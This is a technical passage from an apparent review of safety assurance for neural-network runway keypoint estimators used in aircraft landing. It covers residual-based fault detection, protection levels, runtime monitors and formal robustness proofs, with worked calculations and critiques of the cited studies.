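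If the errors are independent, Gaussian and correctly calibrated, $T$ follows a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared standard Gaussian variables. The number of variables in that sum, called the degrees of freedom, is less than eight because the solver has already fitted the pose to make the mismatches small. A full pose has six unknowns, which leaves two degrees of freedom. If the inertial sensors supply the attitude, only three unknowns remain, which leaves five degrees of freedom.

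With two degrees of freedom, the chance that ordinary noise pushes $T$ above $t$ is $e^{-t/2}$. A false-alarm rate of one in a thousand therefore puts the threshold at

$$t=-2\ln 0.001\approx 13.8 .$$

With five degrees of freedom, the same rate requires a threshold of 20.5.

These thresholds depend on calibration. If the true standard deviation is 1.2 times the predicted one, $T$ is 1.44 times too large on average, and the false-alarm rate at 13.8 rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 8 in 1,000. If the network is underconfident and overstates its uncertainty, $T$ shrinks and the test misses more faults. Valentin and colleagues explain both effects, but then recommend slight underconfidence on the grounds that it keeps the test sensitive, while accepting more false alarms. This contradicts their own explanation, which implies that underconfidence makes the test less sensitive and reduces false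 alarms.

Their printed algorithm also appears to reverse its decision. It computes the chi-squared density at $T$ and rejects the corners if the density is high. With two degrees of freedom, the density is highest at $T=0$, so the printed rule would reject the best fits and accept the worst. The accompanying text describes the test correctly, so this is probably a slip. Swapping the two outcomes would fix the rule for two degrees of freedom but not for five, where the density is also low near zero and the swapped rule would reject some excellent fits. Comparing $T$ itself with a threshold avoids both problems.

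### An injected fault at the far end

Valentin and colleagues first ran the test on the network's ordinary predictions for their validation images, and the values of $T$ closely followed the theoretical distribution. They then displaced the far end of the runway by 184 m on every image, to imitate the network's mistake described earlier, and recomputed $T$. The values for the faulty cases were clearly separated from the normal ones.

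This result is encouraging, but the experimenters injected only one kind of fault, at one size. They plot the separation but don't give a detection rate, and the experiment doesn't show what share of the network's own mistakes the test would catch.

The separation is also clearer than one would expect from simple geometry for a long runway. For the 45 m by 3 km runway seen from 2 km on a 3° path with a 3,000-pixel focal length, moving the far end 184 m closer shifts each far corner by about 2.5 pixels, almost all of it vertically. A full-pose fit can absorb most of this shift by placing the aircraft about 3 m lower and changing the pitch by less than 0.1°. This leaves a 1-pixel mismatch in the width of the far end. If every coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 pixel, the mismatch adds only about 0.5 to $T$, which averages 2 from noise alone.

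The same fault is easier to detect on a shorter runway. On a 1,500 m runway seen from 800 m, it adds about 13 to $T$, which brings $T$ close to the threshold. Smaller predicted uncertainties would also make the fault easier to detect. The published results aren't separated by distance or runway length, so a developer would have to repeat the experiment for the relevant runways and camera. On a long runway, the fault is fairly harmless because it barely changes the pose, just as it barely changes $T$.

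### Errors that leave no residual

The residual test can't detect an error that moves the corners to where they would appear from some other pose. Suppose the aircraft is 2 km away and the estimator places each near corner 1.8 pixels too far out and 8.3 pixels too low, and each far corner 0.3 pixels too far out and 1.3 pixels too low. The estimated corners then exactly match a view from 100 m closer, so $T$ is no larger than it would be for a correct estimate, even if the attitude is known.

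If the solver has to estimate the attitude, the test cannot detect an equal shift of all four corners, for the same reason. Moving every corner 10 pixels to the right looks like a heading change of about 0.2°, so the fit is perfect. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the test weakens as the errors at different corners become more correlated, and that perfectly correlated errors can be impossible to detect.

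Knowing the attitude exposes part of this error. A sideways movement of the aircraft shifts the near corners more than the far ones, so it can't fully explain a uniform shift. In the 2 km example, a uniform shift of 10 pixels adds about 62 to $T$, well above the alarm threshold of 20.5. A 5-pixel shift moves the estimated position 4 m sideways and adds about 16 to $T$, which with ordinary noise would trigger the alarm on roughly half of images. A heading error of 0.1° in the inertial sensors would have almost the same effect on $T$, so the alarm doesn't show whether the network or the supplied attitude is wrong.

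The most dangerous undetectable error may be locking on to the wrong runway. If a parallel runway has the same dimensions, its corners fit the surveyed shape perfectly, and the estimated position is wrong by the distance between the two. Runways of different sizes can also be confused if they have the same proportions. A runway 60 m wide and 4 km long, seen from 2 km, gives the same image as one 45 m wide and 3 km long seen from 1.5 km, so a single image cannot distinguish them without an independent height measurement. Pilots also confuse runways, and the FAA says that parallel runways, including offset ones, contribute to more landings on the wrong surface than any other layout.

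Detecting a wrong runway requires information from outside the image. Thys, Macabiau and colleagues, in *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications*, suggest using an external position estimate to limit where in the image the software searches for the runway. For runways 300 m apart, the estimate's sideways error must be well below 150 m, which is much easier to achieve than the accuracy landing requires. The estimate must also be available when the camera is needed most, such as during a satellite navigation outage.

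Errors in the camera model can also pass the residual test, because a wrong focal length has almost the same effect as a change in distance. *Integrity of Visual Navigation* (2022), a review of the field, points out that calibration leaves some bias in every measurement and that in most cases integrity monitoring must account for it.

Several faults at once are harder to handle than one. *New Advanced RAIM Improved Availability* concludes that no conventional RAIM method can detect misleading information from simultaneous satellite faults reliably enough for the demanding approaches it considers. With a camera, a single misplaced corner already produces two faulty measurements, one horizontal and one vertical.

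This limits what the software can do after an alarm. If it drops one corner from a full-pose fit, six measurements remain for six unknowns, and a pose will usually fit them exactly whichever corner it dropped. The test can therefore detect a fault but can't identify the faulty corner, so the software has to discard the image. If the attitude is known, dropping a corner leaves three spare measurements, which may be enough to find the fault and continue.

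### From an undetected fault to a protection level

The pose may still be wrong after the test passes. The protection level is a bound on the pose error, which the error should exceed without an alarm no more often than the permitted integrity risk. If the protection level is below the alert limit, the system may use the pose. If it is above, the system has to declare itself unavailable, even though the actual error may be small.

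No finite bound exists if any fault is possible, because a fault that imitates another pose can be as large as it likes. Bruvik and colleagues therefore list fault hypotheses. One is that no corner is faulty, and each of the others names a set of corners that may be wrong by any amount in any direction. The remaining corners must be sufficient to fix the pose. With $n$ keypoints and $m$ unknowns, this limits the number of faulty keypoints to

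$$s\le n-\frac m2 .$$

Four corners and a full pose allow only one faulty corner. The calculation then has five steps:

1. Choose a false-alarm rate, which sets the threshold $\tau$ for $\sqrt T$.
2. Divide the permitted integrity risk in half, one half for ordinary noise and the other for faults.
3. Find the bound on ordinary noise, $k\sigma_j$, where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of pose component $j$ and $k$ comes from the Gaussian distribution.
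4. Divide the fault half of the risk by the total probability of the listed faults. This gives the permitted chance of missing a fault, and hence $\bar\lambda$, the size of residual at which the test misses a fault exactly that often.
5. For each hypothesis, find the direction of fault that causes the largest pose error for the smallest residual. This ratio is the slope $g_{S,j}$, where $S$ is the set of faulty keypoints.

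The protection level adds the worst undetected fault to the noise:

$$\mathrm{PL}_j=\bar\lambda\,\max_S g_{S,j}+k\,\sigma_j .$$

Three altimeters that measure the same height, each with 1 m of independent noise, are a simpler example. If one is wrong by $b$ metres, the average moves by $b/3$. The readings differ from the average by $2b/3$, $-b/3$ and $-b/3$, so the residual has length $0.82b$ and the slope is $0.33/0.82\approx0.41$. With $\bar\lambda=7.0$ and $k=4.6$, the fault contributes 2.9 m and the noise 2.6 m, giving a protection level of 5.5 m. If all three altimeters are wrong by the same amount, the residual is zero and the bound fails.

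The values 7.0 and 4.6 are approximately those in Bruvik and colleagues' runway simulation. The simulation allows a false-alarm rate and an integrity risk of $10^{-5}$ each, and assumes each corner is faulty with probability $10^{-4}$. The threshold for $T$ is then 23.0. The four single-corner faults have a total probability of about $4\times10^{-4}$, so the test is allowed to miss about 1.2% of them.

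### Why four corners give such wide bounds

In the simulation, a camera with a focal length of about 7,350 pixels was 1 km from a runway 50 m wide and 3 km long, and each coordinate had 1 pixel of independent noise. When the full pose was estimated from four corners, the along-track protection level exceeded 400 m.

The pinhole formula shows where most of this comes from. The solver finds the distance mainly from the width of the near end. If one near corner is wrong, a change in the other pose components can explain nearly everything except the width of the far end, which hardly changes with distance. One pixel of far-end width corresponds to

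$$\frac{(d+L)^2}{fW}=\frac{4000^2}{7353\times50}\approx 44\ \text{m},$$

where $L$ is the runway length. The test reaches its permitted miss rate when the far-end width disagrees by 7.0 standard deviations, or 9.9 pixels, since two independent corners give a width error of 1.4 pixels. By then the distance is wrong by about 430 m. Ordinary noise adds only about 18 m. The same estimate gives about 740 m at 2 km, in line with the published level of over 700 m.

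In this worst case, a near corner could be more than 100 pixels out of place. The fitted pose would also put the aircraft about 80 m too high or too low, so even a rough altimeter could reveal an error that is undetectable from the corners alone.

Bruvik and colleagues studied two ways to tighten the bound. One is to add keypoints along the runway edges. At 1 km, increasing the number of keypoints from 4 to 20 reduced the along-track level from 400 m to about 32 m, and 30 keypoints reduced it to below 26 m. For large numbers of keypoints, the level falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, but this scaling alone would reduce it only to about 180 m at 20 keypoints, so most of the improvement comes from having more than one weak check on the near corners. Monitoring two simultaneous faults in a full-pose fit also requires at least five keypoints.

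The simulation gives every added point independent noise, which is optimistic. A network may misplace a whole painted edge, and then all the points on it move together. A point halfway along a plain edge also has no visible feature marking its position along the edge, so a real network would probably locate it less precisely in that direction.

The other remedy is to supply the attitude. Bruvik and colleagues report that full-pose levels are about ten times those for position alone. At 2 km with four corners, the sideways and vertical levels were between 24 and 52 m for a full pose, and about 2.5 m and 6 m with known attitude. The along-track level fell by a smaller factor, to just under 140 m. These figures apply only if the supplied attitude is exact, so a real system would have to add the effect of attitude errors.

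Under the illustrative alert limits used earlier (60 m along the track and 10 m sideways), the 2 km position-only result would pass sideways but fail along the track. The 20-keypoint result at 1 km would pass along the track. *Integrity of Visual Navigation* gives civil aviation landing limits on the order of ten metres, which neither result meets along the track. A landing system could still use the camera for lateral guidance and take distance or height from another sensor.

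### The unproven inputs

Bruvik and colleagues say that anyone using these bounds in operation must first establish the detector's fault rate per keypoint and validate its calibration, since understated uncertainties make the bounds too small. Satellite navigation has historical fault records but neural networks do not, so the paper assumes a fault rate of $10^{-4}$.

A higher fault rate widens the bound, and a high enough rate leaves no finite protection level. With four corners and a full pose, the calculation can't cover faults at two or more corners, so their probability must be subtracted from the permitted risk of $10^{-5}$. If each corner fails independently with probability $p$, that probability is about $6p^2$. At $p=10^{-4}$ it is $6\times10^{-8}$, which is negligible, but at about $p=1.3\times10^{-3}$ it uses up all the permitted risk.

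Corners probably don't fail independently either. The 184 m mistake moved both far corners at once, and the four-corner full-pose bound doesn't cover two-corner faults. If a network misplaces a runway end on one image in 100,000, that failure alone equals the permitted risk. Developers therefore need to count joint faults on real images as well as single-corner faults.

The permitted risk in the simulation is also higher than an instrument approach would allow. Thys and colleagues allow a risk of $2\times10^{-7}$ per approach for the onboard monitoring of a camera-based system designed for Category I, the least demanding grade of precision approach. They assign $4\times10^{-8}$ of this to ordinary noise, which leaves $1.6\times10^{-7}$ for vision faults, although the paper prints $1.6\times10^{-8}$, probably by mistake. They assume a fault on $1.6\times10^{-4}$ of approaches, so the monitor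 is allowed to miss one fault in 1,000. They base this fault rate on an earlier suggestion of $10^{-4}$ plus a safety margin, and they too say the real rate is hard to establish.

Tightening the permitted risk to $2\times10^{-7}$, with the other settings unchanged, would increase the four-corner estimate at 1 km by only about a fifth, because Gaussian tails fall off steeply. Proving the inputs is harder, since a network's errors are least likely to follow a Gaussian distribution in those tails.

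### Monitors of conditions, images and the model

The residual test looks only at the output. Other monitors can reject an image before the network processes it, or look for signs of trouble inside the network. Dario and colleagues divide monitors into three kinds according to what they check:

| Monitor | What it checks | Version in their experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Whether the aircraft is in the stated operating conditions | Position and attitude against the landing cone |
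| Out-of-distribution | Whether the image resembles the training images | Brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges |
| Out-of-model-scope | Whether the model is likely to be wrong on this image | Patterns in the network's internal features |

The residual test belongs to the third kind, among the methods that check whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another.

The operating-domain monitor applies fixed rules, so engineers can verify it by conventional means. But it needs other sensors, and if satellite navigation has failed, it may have no independent position to check. The version that used LARD images also could not check the weather, because those images come with no weather data.

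The out-of-distribution monitor uses a statistical distribution for each of the four image properties, fitted to the training images. It rejects an image if any property falls in the extreme tails of its distribution, for example beyond the 1% quantile. It runs without the network, so it does not measure whether the network can handle the image.

The experiment monitored a runway detector that draws bounding boxes, not a keypoint estimator. The test set had 2,212 rendered LARD images of 79 runways that were new to the model. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of their combined area, and an image counted as wrong if it had any missed or false detection. All figures are percentages, and every column except the last is a share of all images:

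| Monitors | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Correct, rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Operating domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Model scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| Domain and model scope | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors together removed about half of the errors, and that this combined gain was nearly the sum of their individual gains. They take this as evidence that the monitors complement one another.

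The last column, calculated from their figures, is less favourable. The three monitors together rejected 41% of all images, but the error rate among the accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Rejecting 41% of images at random would have removed 41% of the errors. The first two monitors were barely better than random rejection on these images. The monitor based on internal features was clearly better, since 38% of the images it rejected contained errors.

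This comparison is a little unfair as a test of the operating-domain monitor, which is meant to enforce the approved conditions whether or not the model would have been accurate outside them. But the error rate among accepted outputs is what matters for a pilot or filter that receives them, and here it hardly changed.

The out-of-distribution monitor was more useful on damaged images. Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of corruption at three strengths and left the recorded position and attitude unchanged, so the operating-domain monitor could not respond. These are some of the results for the out-of-distribution monitor, as percentages of all images:

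| Corruption | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Correct, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 8.9 | 15.3 | 31.1 |
| Heavy fog | 28.1 | 1.2 | 66.6 |
| Medium frosted blur | 6.0 | 32.7 | 13.4 |
| Heavy Gaussian noise | 81.6 | 0 | 18.4 |

Under heavy noise, the monitor rejected every image, which is reasonable when the model is wrong on four in five. In heavy fog, it rejected 95% of images, although the detector was correct on 71%. The monitor missed most errors caused by medium frosted blur, presumably because the blur left the four image properties within their usual ranges. Adding the internal-feature monitor reduced accepted errors in that case only from 32.7% to 27.5%.

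None of these results shows how the monitors would perform on corner errors of a few pixels, which the overlap test can miss. A keypoint version of the experiment should count an image as wrong when its pose error exceeds the alert limit. It should also include the residual test, to show which errors the other monitors catch that the residual test misses.

### Trading missed faults against lost approaches

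Every monitor has a setting that trades missed faults against false rejections. At the threshold of 13.8, one good image in 1,000 fails the residual test. With 600 images per approach, as in the earlier example, about 45% of approaches would have at least one false rejection if the errors were independent between images. Raising the threshold to 23.0 reduces this to about 0.6%, but increases the fault part of the protection level in the earlier estimate by nearly a fifth.

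The system can continue an approach after one rejected image because a filter can use inertial measurements to update the position estimate for a short time, until the next acceptable image. This works well for isolated rejections but not for rejections caused by fog or the aircraft's position, which tend to last. Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability of their monitored system is still too low for safety-critical use.

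The consequences of a false rejection also depend on what else can guide the aircraft. Thys and colleagues run two navigation solutions in parallel, a main one that uses satellites and inertial sensors and a second that uses the camera and inertial sensors. The aircraft follows the main solution and switches to the camera only if the satellite service fails, so a false alarm in the camera system interrupts the approach only during such a failure. Keeping the solutions separate also prevents camera faults from tightening the integrity requirements on satellite navigation.

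Under this arrangement, the camera system can be unavailable fairly often. Thys and colleagues assume that weather prevents camera measurements on one approach in 20, and allow false alarms to interrupt them on a further 3 in 100. Continuity requirements apply to the last 15 seconds of the approach. With one test a second, the false-alarm rate can therefore be about 2 in 1,000 per test, which corresponds to a threshold of 12.4 with two degrees of freedom.

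Even with this lower threshold, the full-pose estimate for four corners at 1 km remains above 400 m if the monitor may miss no more than one fault in 1,000. Adjusting the threshold can't make up for the lack of spare measurements. A usable system needs accurate attitude, more keypoints with sufficiently independent errors, or another source of distance and height.

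## Robustness proofs and inspection of the network's internals

A held-out test shows where the network places the corners in particular images, but not whether it would place them differently if the light changed slightly or a vehicle stood beside the runway. Formal verification proves a limit on the keypoint errors over a set of related images. Feature analysis examines the inside of the trained network to find which patterns in the image its output depends on.

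### What a robustness proof states

Let $X_0$ be an ordinary image, called the seed, and let $\mathcal X$ be a set of altered versions of it. If $v_k$ is the labelled value of keypoint coordinate $k$, $F_k$ the network's estimate and $\delta_k$ the tolerance, the claim to be proved is

$$|F_k(X)-v_k|\le\delta_k\qquad\text{for every image }X\in\mathcal X\text{ and every }k.$$

The set usually contains infinitely many images, so nobody can test them all. Instead, a verifier, the software that attempts the proof, calculates a range for every value the network computes, layer by layer. If the final ranges satisfy the tolerance, the claim is true, because the real outputs always lie inside them.

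The ranges are usually wider than they need to be. Suppose two units both copy a pixel whose value lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The difference is always zero, but the two ranges alone allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. This excess builds up over many layers. When the ranges are too wide to settle the claim, the verifier can split the problem into smaller cases and try again, which takes time.

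A method is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it certifies every true one. Safety requires soundness. An incomplete method is still usable, but when it fails to find a proof, the claim about the network may be either true or false.

### A landing network with 16 keypoints

In *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (2023), Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues verified a Boeing prototype for landing. Its network finds 16 points on the runway: the four corners, four points on the threshold marking and eight on the touchdown markings. The network has 75 layers and about 2 million weights, takes greyscale images of 112 by 112 pixels, and picks the cell with the highest value in each keypoint's heatmap.

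The requirement was that no keypoint may move by even one cell. The researchers chose 20 images at random and allowed three hours for each proof:

| Change | Largest size | Proved | Counterexample found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
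| Noise | $10^{-8}$ | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise | $10^{-3}$ | 0 | 8 | 12 |

The paper doesn't give the scale of the pixel values. If they run from 0 to 1, a brightness change of 0.05 is about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, which is a meaningful range. A change of 0.0005, which was enough to move a keypoint on two images, would be about an eighth of one step.

The noise results are much weaker. A single number describes a brightness change, while noise can change each of the 12,544 pixels independently, so the verifier has far more cases to cover. A noise level of $10^{-8}$ is smaller than the rounding step of a 32-bit number for a mid-grey pixel, so a proof at that level adds almost nothing to running the network once on the original image. At a noise level of a quarter of a brightness step, the verifier proved none of the 20.

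Kouvaros and colleagues also confined the noise to small areas around the keypoints. At a noise level of 0.01, the network was robust on every image when the areas were 2 pixels in size and on none when they were 64 pixels.

The counterexamples are probably the most useful result for a developer. Each is a specific image that moves a predicted keypoint, and it often looks identical to the original. Kouvaros and colleagues conclude that the network is likely to introduce pose errors in service.

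The requirement compares each prediction with the network's own prediction on the seed rather than with the label, so a network that consistently placed a corner on a taxiway would pass. The grid is also too coarse. The original frames measure 4,000 by 3,096 pixels, so if the whole frame is shrunk to 112 by 112, one cell covers about 36 by 28 original pixels. Proving that a keypoint stays in its cell therefore can't support a tolerance of 0.7 pixels in the full frame.

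### From a pose limit to a classification problem

Luo and colleagues start from the pose requirement and work back to the network. Their example is the parked airplane with 23 keypoints, and the method has six steps:

1. Set limits on the pose error. The basic limits are 10° about each axis and 4, 4 and 20 m along the three axes.
2. Calculate how much each pose component changes per pixel of error in each keypoint coordinate, treating PnP as a straight-line function near the true pose.
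3. Give each coordinate its own tolerance in whole pixels, as large as the pose limits allow.
4. Divide each heatmap into rectangular patches, with one centred on the labelled keypoint and just wide enough to cover its tolerance.
5. Define the set of altered images.
6. Ask the verifier whether the patch around the true keypoint has the highest average value for every image in the set.

Step 3 resembles the earlier calculation of a runway-corner tolerance, except that each coordinate can have a different value. If $P_{ij}$ is the change in pose component $i$ per pixel of error in coordinate $j$, and $b_i$ is the limit on that component, the tolerances must satisfy

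$$\kappa\sum_j |P_{ij}|\,\delta_j\le b_i .$$

The safety factor $\kappa$ shrinks the tolerances to allow for the straight-line approximation.

Treating each patch as a category turns keypoint localization into a classification problem, which existing verifiers can handle. A tolerance of 2 pixels in each direction gives patches 5 pixels wide, so a 64 by 64 heatmap has about 170 patches instead of 4,096 pixels. The verifier checks that the correct patch always scores highest.

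For the input set, Luo and colleagues take the seed and several altered copies, and include every possible blend of them:

$$X=\sum_{i=0}^{n}w_iX_i,\qquad w_i\ge0,\quad \sum_{i=0}^{n}w_i=1 .$$

This works very well for brightness, because the blends of a slightly darker and a slightly brighter copy include every level in between. The blends are less realistic when the copies contain pasted-in vehicles or people. If one copy has a truck on the left and another has it on the right, their blend shows two half-transparent trucks. No blend shows one solid truck halfway between, so the proof doesn't cover a truck driving across the scene.

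The main experiments used 200 seed images and a small network with about 657,000 weights and 64 by 64 inputs. These are the results with four altered copies per seed, each containing one pasted-in object:

| Pose limits | $\kappa$ | Proved, objects beside airplane | Proved, objects over airplane | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 | 55% | 28% | 73 s / 109 s |
| Basic | 1.5 | 17% | 11% | 128 s / 184 s |
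| 1.5 times basic | 1 | 86% | 50% | 23 s / 60 s |
| 1.5 times basic | 1.5 | 53% | 29% | 79 s / 110 s |

The percentages exclude seeds on which the network already broke the pose limits. Brightness changes of up to 2 steps and contrast changes of up to 1% gave rates close to those for objects beside the airplane.

The second network was a ResNet-18 with about 12 million weights and 256 by 256 inputs. Luo and colleagues verified it against 3 by 3 squares of random pixels, using the looser pose limits and $\kappa=1$. They proved robustness in 93.5% of cases with squares away from the airplane, taking about 5 minutes per case, and in 94% of cases with squares over keypoints, taking about 26 minutes per case. These rates are higher than the small network's, but the disturbance was much smaller, so they don't show that the larger network is more robust.

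### Two approximations behind the proof

Step 2 approximates PnP as linear, so the pose can be out of tolerance even when every keypoint is within its own. Luo and colleagues measured how often this happens by moving every coordinate to the edge of its tolerance in random directions, 5,000 times for each of 3,000 images. With the basic limits and $\kappa=1$, about 1 combination in 1,000 exceeded a pose limit. Raising $\kappa$ to 1.5 reduced this to 7 in a million, but the share of images with a proof fell from 55% to 17%. The pose guarantee is therefore statistical, although the proof about the patches is exact.

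The other approximation concerns how the network computes the keypoint. The original network can use a weighted average over the whole heatmap, like soft-argmax, while the verified version finds the highest patch. Luo and colleagues prove that the two agree to within the tolerance if every heatmap has a single peak and is symmetric about it. To support this assumption, they report that the heatmaps from 3,000 seeds and 4,000 altered images were mostly close to symmetric.

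The assumption fails in the case that matters most for runways, when the heatmap has a second peak. Suppose 60% of the weight is on the true corner and 40% is on a similar-looking taxiway edge 20 pixels away. The image would pass the check because the patch at the true corner has the highest average, but the weighted average position would be 8 pixels off. A developer using soft-argmax would need to prove that second peaks can't occur anywhere in the set, or verify the averaging step itself.

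### Why separate tolerances are conservative

Separate tolerances for each keypoint must be safe even when every keypoint errs in the worst direction at once, so they rule out many harmless combinations. In the earlier 2 km runway example, the 0.7-pixel tolerance would reject a result in which both near corners move 3 pixels to the right, although the sideways error is only 2 m. The tolerances in that example cover only about 5% of the area of acceptable error pairs.

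The loss grows with the number of keypoints. For the airplane's 23 points, Luo and colleagues sampled acceptable pose errors and calculated the keypoint shifts each would cause. With the basic limits and $\kappa=1$, only about 3 in 100,000 of the sampled errors produced shifts within all the separate tolerances.

Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, therefore verify all keypoints jointly. In their small example, two keypoints lie on a 3 by 3 grid, one at the centre and one in the top-left corner, and the four coordinate errors must add up to between −1 and 1. Of the 81 possible pairs of positions, 30 meet this condition. Separate tolerances allow only three pairs, in which the corner keypoint stays in place and the centre keypoint either stays in place or moves one pixel sideways.

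The joint method first calculates a set that contains every group of heatmaps the network could produce from the altered images. It then writes the search for a failure as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solution is a group of heatmaps in the set whose highest cells give an unacceptable combination of keypoint errors. If there is no solution, the network is robust for that set of images. If there is one, the result is inconclusive, because the calculated set is larger than the network's true set of outputs and the network may never produce those heatmaps.

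The method works on the highest cell directly, so it needs neither patches nor the symmetry assumption, but it doesn't cover soft-argmax. Without simplification, the program would need about 94,000 yes-or-no variables, one for each cell of the 23 heatmaps. Luo and Liu remove cells that can never be the highest, which leaves about 50 variables on average when the objects are beside the airplane and roughly 800 to 2,000 when they overlap it.

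They used the small network again, with up to four altered copies per seed. The table gives the results for four copies. "Passed sampling" means that the network met the requirement on all of 100 random blends:

| Pose limits | Objects | Seeds counted | Passed sampling | Proved jointly | Proved separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Beside airplane | 200 | 100% | 97% | 53% |
| Half | Beside airplane | 198 | 100% | 98% | 0% |
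| One fifth | Beside airplane | 190 | 99.5% | 62% | 0% |
| One tenth | Beside airplane | 97 | 91% | 7% | 0% |
| Basic | Over airplane | 126 | 100% | 52% | 31% |
| Half | Over airplane | 126 | 100% | 47% | 0% |
| One fifth | Over airplane | 115 | 89%* | 21% | 0% |
| One tenth | Over airplane | 53 | 68% | 2% | 0% |

Fewer seeds are counted when the objects overlap the airplane, because random placement seldom put enough objects over it. There were 157 seeds with at least three such copies, and 31 of these had no fourth. The starred figure is printed in the paper, but the counts beside it, 105 of 115, give 91%.

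The joint method proves far more cases than the method with separate tolerances, especially under tighter limits, where the latter proves none. The separate tolerances are whole pixels on a coarse grid, so tight limits probably left many keypoints with no allowance. The joint method is slower. With the basic limits, it took 36 seconds per seed for objects beside the airplane, compared with 22 seconds for the separate method, and 231 seconds compared with 66 for objects over the airplane.

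The true share of robust seeds lies between the proved share and the share that passed sampling. With the basic limits and objects beside the airplane, these differ by only 3 percentage points. At a tenth of those limits (1° and 0.4, 0.4 and 2 m), the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 91%. Luo and Liu attribute the gap to the oversized set of heatmaps. That row also excludes more than half of the 200 seeds because their keypoint errors were already unacceptable in the unaltered images.

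Sampling can also miss the most realistic images in the set, those showing one solid vehicle, which the proof does cover. If the blending weights for five images are drawn uniformly, most samples show several faint objects, and there is only about a 4% chance that any of 100 samples gives 90% or more of the weight to one altered copy.

Joint tolerances rely more heavily on the linear approximation. The airplane's keypoints have 46 coordinates and its pose has only six components, so many combinations of large keypoint errors cancel out in the approximation. The joint tolerance puts almost no limit on these combinations, but the real PnP calculation is nonlinear, so large errors may not cancel. The verified rate counts proofs about keypoints, so a developer would still have to check the resulting poses. With four runway corners, a residual test is good at detecting the combinations that cancel.

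### Where the proofs stop

These proofs cover image changes that are small compared with the range of conditions in which an aircraft operates. Daedalean's limits for its landing system allowed an average image brightness from 30 to 140, while Luo and colleagues verified brightness changes of 2 steps either way. Moving the camera changes the image in a more complicated way than changing the brightness does, because every edge shifts. Luo and colleagues leave viewpoint changes to future work.

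Researchers have begun to verify robustness to viewpoint changes on tasks simpler than keypoint estimation. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) deals with homographies, the image distortions that a change of viewpoint produces in a flat scene. Its runway example uses LARD images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels so that current verifiers can handle them, which removes the detail a keypoint estimator needs. The network only decides whether a runway is present, and the dataset leaves out runways of intermediate size to make the two classes easier to separate.

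Network size also limits robustness proofs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) states that European and US guidance calls for evidence that a model is stable and robust across the whole ODD, including edge cases. The paper also explains that the computation required by Reluplex, an early verifier, grows exponentially with network size, which confines it to small regions around chosen inputs. Newer methods have handled networks with 12 million weights, but still only around individual images.

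A proof applies to only one set of weights, so engineers have to repeat it after converting the network for the aircraft's processor. Outsiders can't easily repeat the published landing proofs because, as Bougacha and colleagues note, such work typically uses proprietary data or a single simulator. A bound on single images also doesn't show that the aircraft stays on its path. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) tries to show this by modelling how the aircraft's position determines the image.

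### Splitting the network's features into content and style

Verification bounds the network's internal values without examining what they represent. Valentin and colleagues (2026) examine whether those values describe the runway or only the look of a particular image source, which other images may not share.

Their runway-corner estimator divides its 224 by 224 input into 256 square patches and describes each with 384 numbers, called an embedding. The final step is so small that nearly all the work of finding the corners must happen in the embeddings. A single number in an embedding rarely has a clear meaning, so the researchers looked for directions instead, meaning fixed patterns across all 384 numbers. They approximate each embedding $z$ as

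$$z\approx x_1d_1+x_2d_2+\dots+x_{512}d_{512},$$

where the $d_j$ are 512 learned directions, or features, and at most eight of the strengths $x_j$ are non-zero. An algorithm called K-SVD finds the directions by alternating between two steps. It chooses the best eight features for each embedding, then adjusts the features to reduce the remaining error.

They next measured how often each feature is active in each of the four LARDv2 image sources they used. They scored unevenness as the standard deviation of the four rates divided by their mean. A feature active on 4%, 5%, 5% and 6% of patches scores 0.14, and one active on 18%, 1%, 1% and 0% scores 1.5. Features that score below the median count as content, and those above it as style.

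Pictures of the patches that activate a feature most strongly give a rough check on these labels. Valentin and colleagues show four content features, which respond to elements such as threshold markings, tarmac edges and the horizon, and four style features, which respond to rendering artefacts and ground textures. They describe the selection as slightly curated, and it covers only 8 of the 512 features.

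To measure how much the output relies on each feature, they multiply its average strength over all patches by the weight that the final step gives it:

$$\text{score}_j=\lVert Wd_j\rVert\;\mathbb E\,|x_j| .$$

Here $W$ holds the weights of the final step. Content features received 81.7% of the total score, with a spread of 5.4 points over five training runs.

### What the 82% can show

The same analysis of the network trained from random weights gave 79.8%, with a spread of 4.4 points. That network's average test error was 7.4 pixels, compared with 4.4 pixels for the pretrained one. The reliance score therefore didn't distinguish the two networks despite their clear difference in error, and Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that it can't explain that difference.

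The median split always labels the least uneven half of the features as content, even if every feature is tied to one image source. A fixed threshold, or a written specification of which features should be content, would avoid this. The researchers list such a specification among the steps still needed for certification.

The score may also favour content features for a reason unrelated to the final step. Suppose that step weighted all features equally. Suppose also that content features were active at the same rate in all four sources, while style features were active at that rate in only one. With equal numbers of images from each source, a style feature would have a quarter of the average strength of a content feature, and content would receive

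$$\frac{1}{1+\tfrac14}=80\%$$

of the total. Real features are less tidy, so this doesn't prove that the 82% has no meaning. It does show why the experiment needs a control, such as the same score calculated with random weights in the final step. If random weights also gave about 80%, the result would tell a reviewer nothing about what training had achieved.

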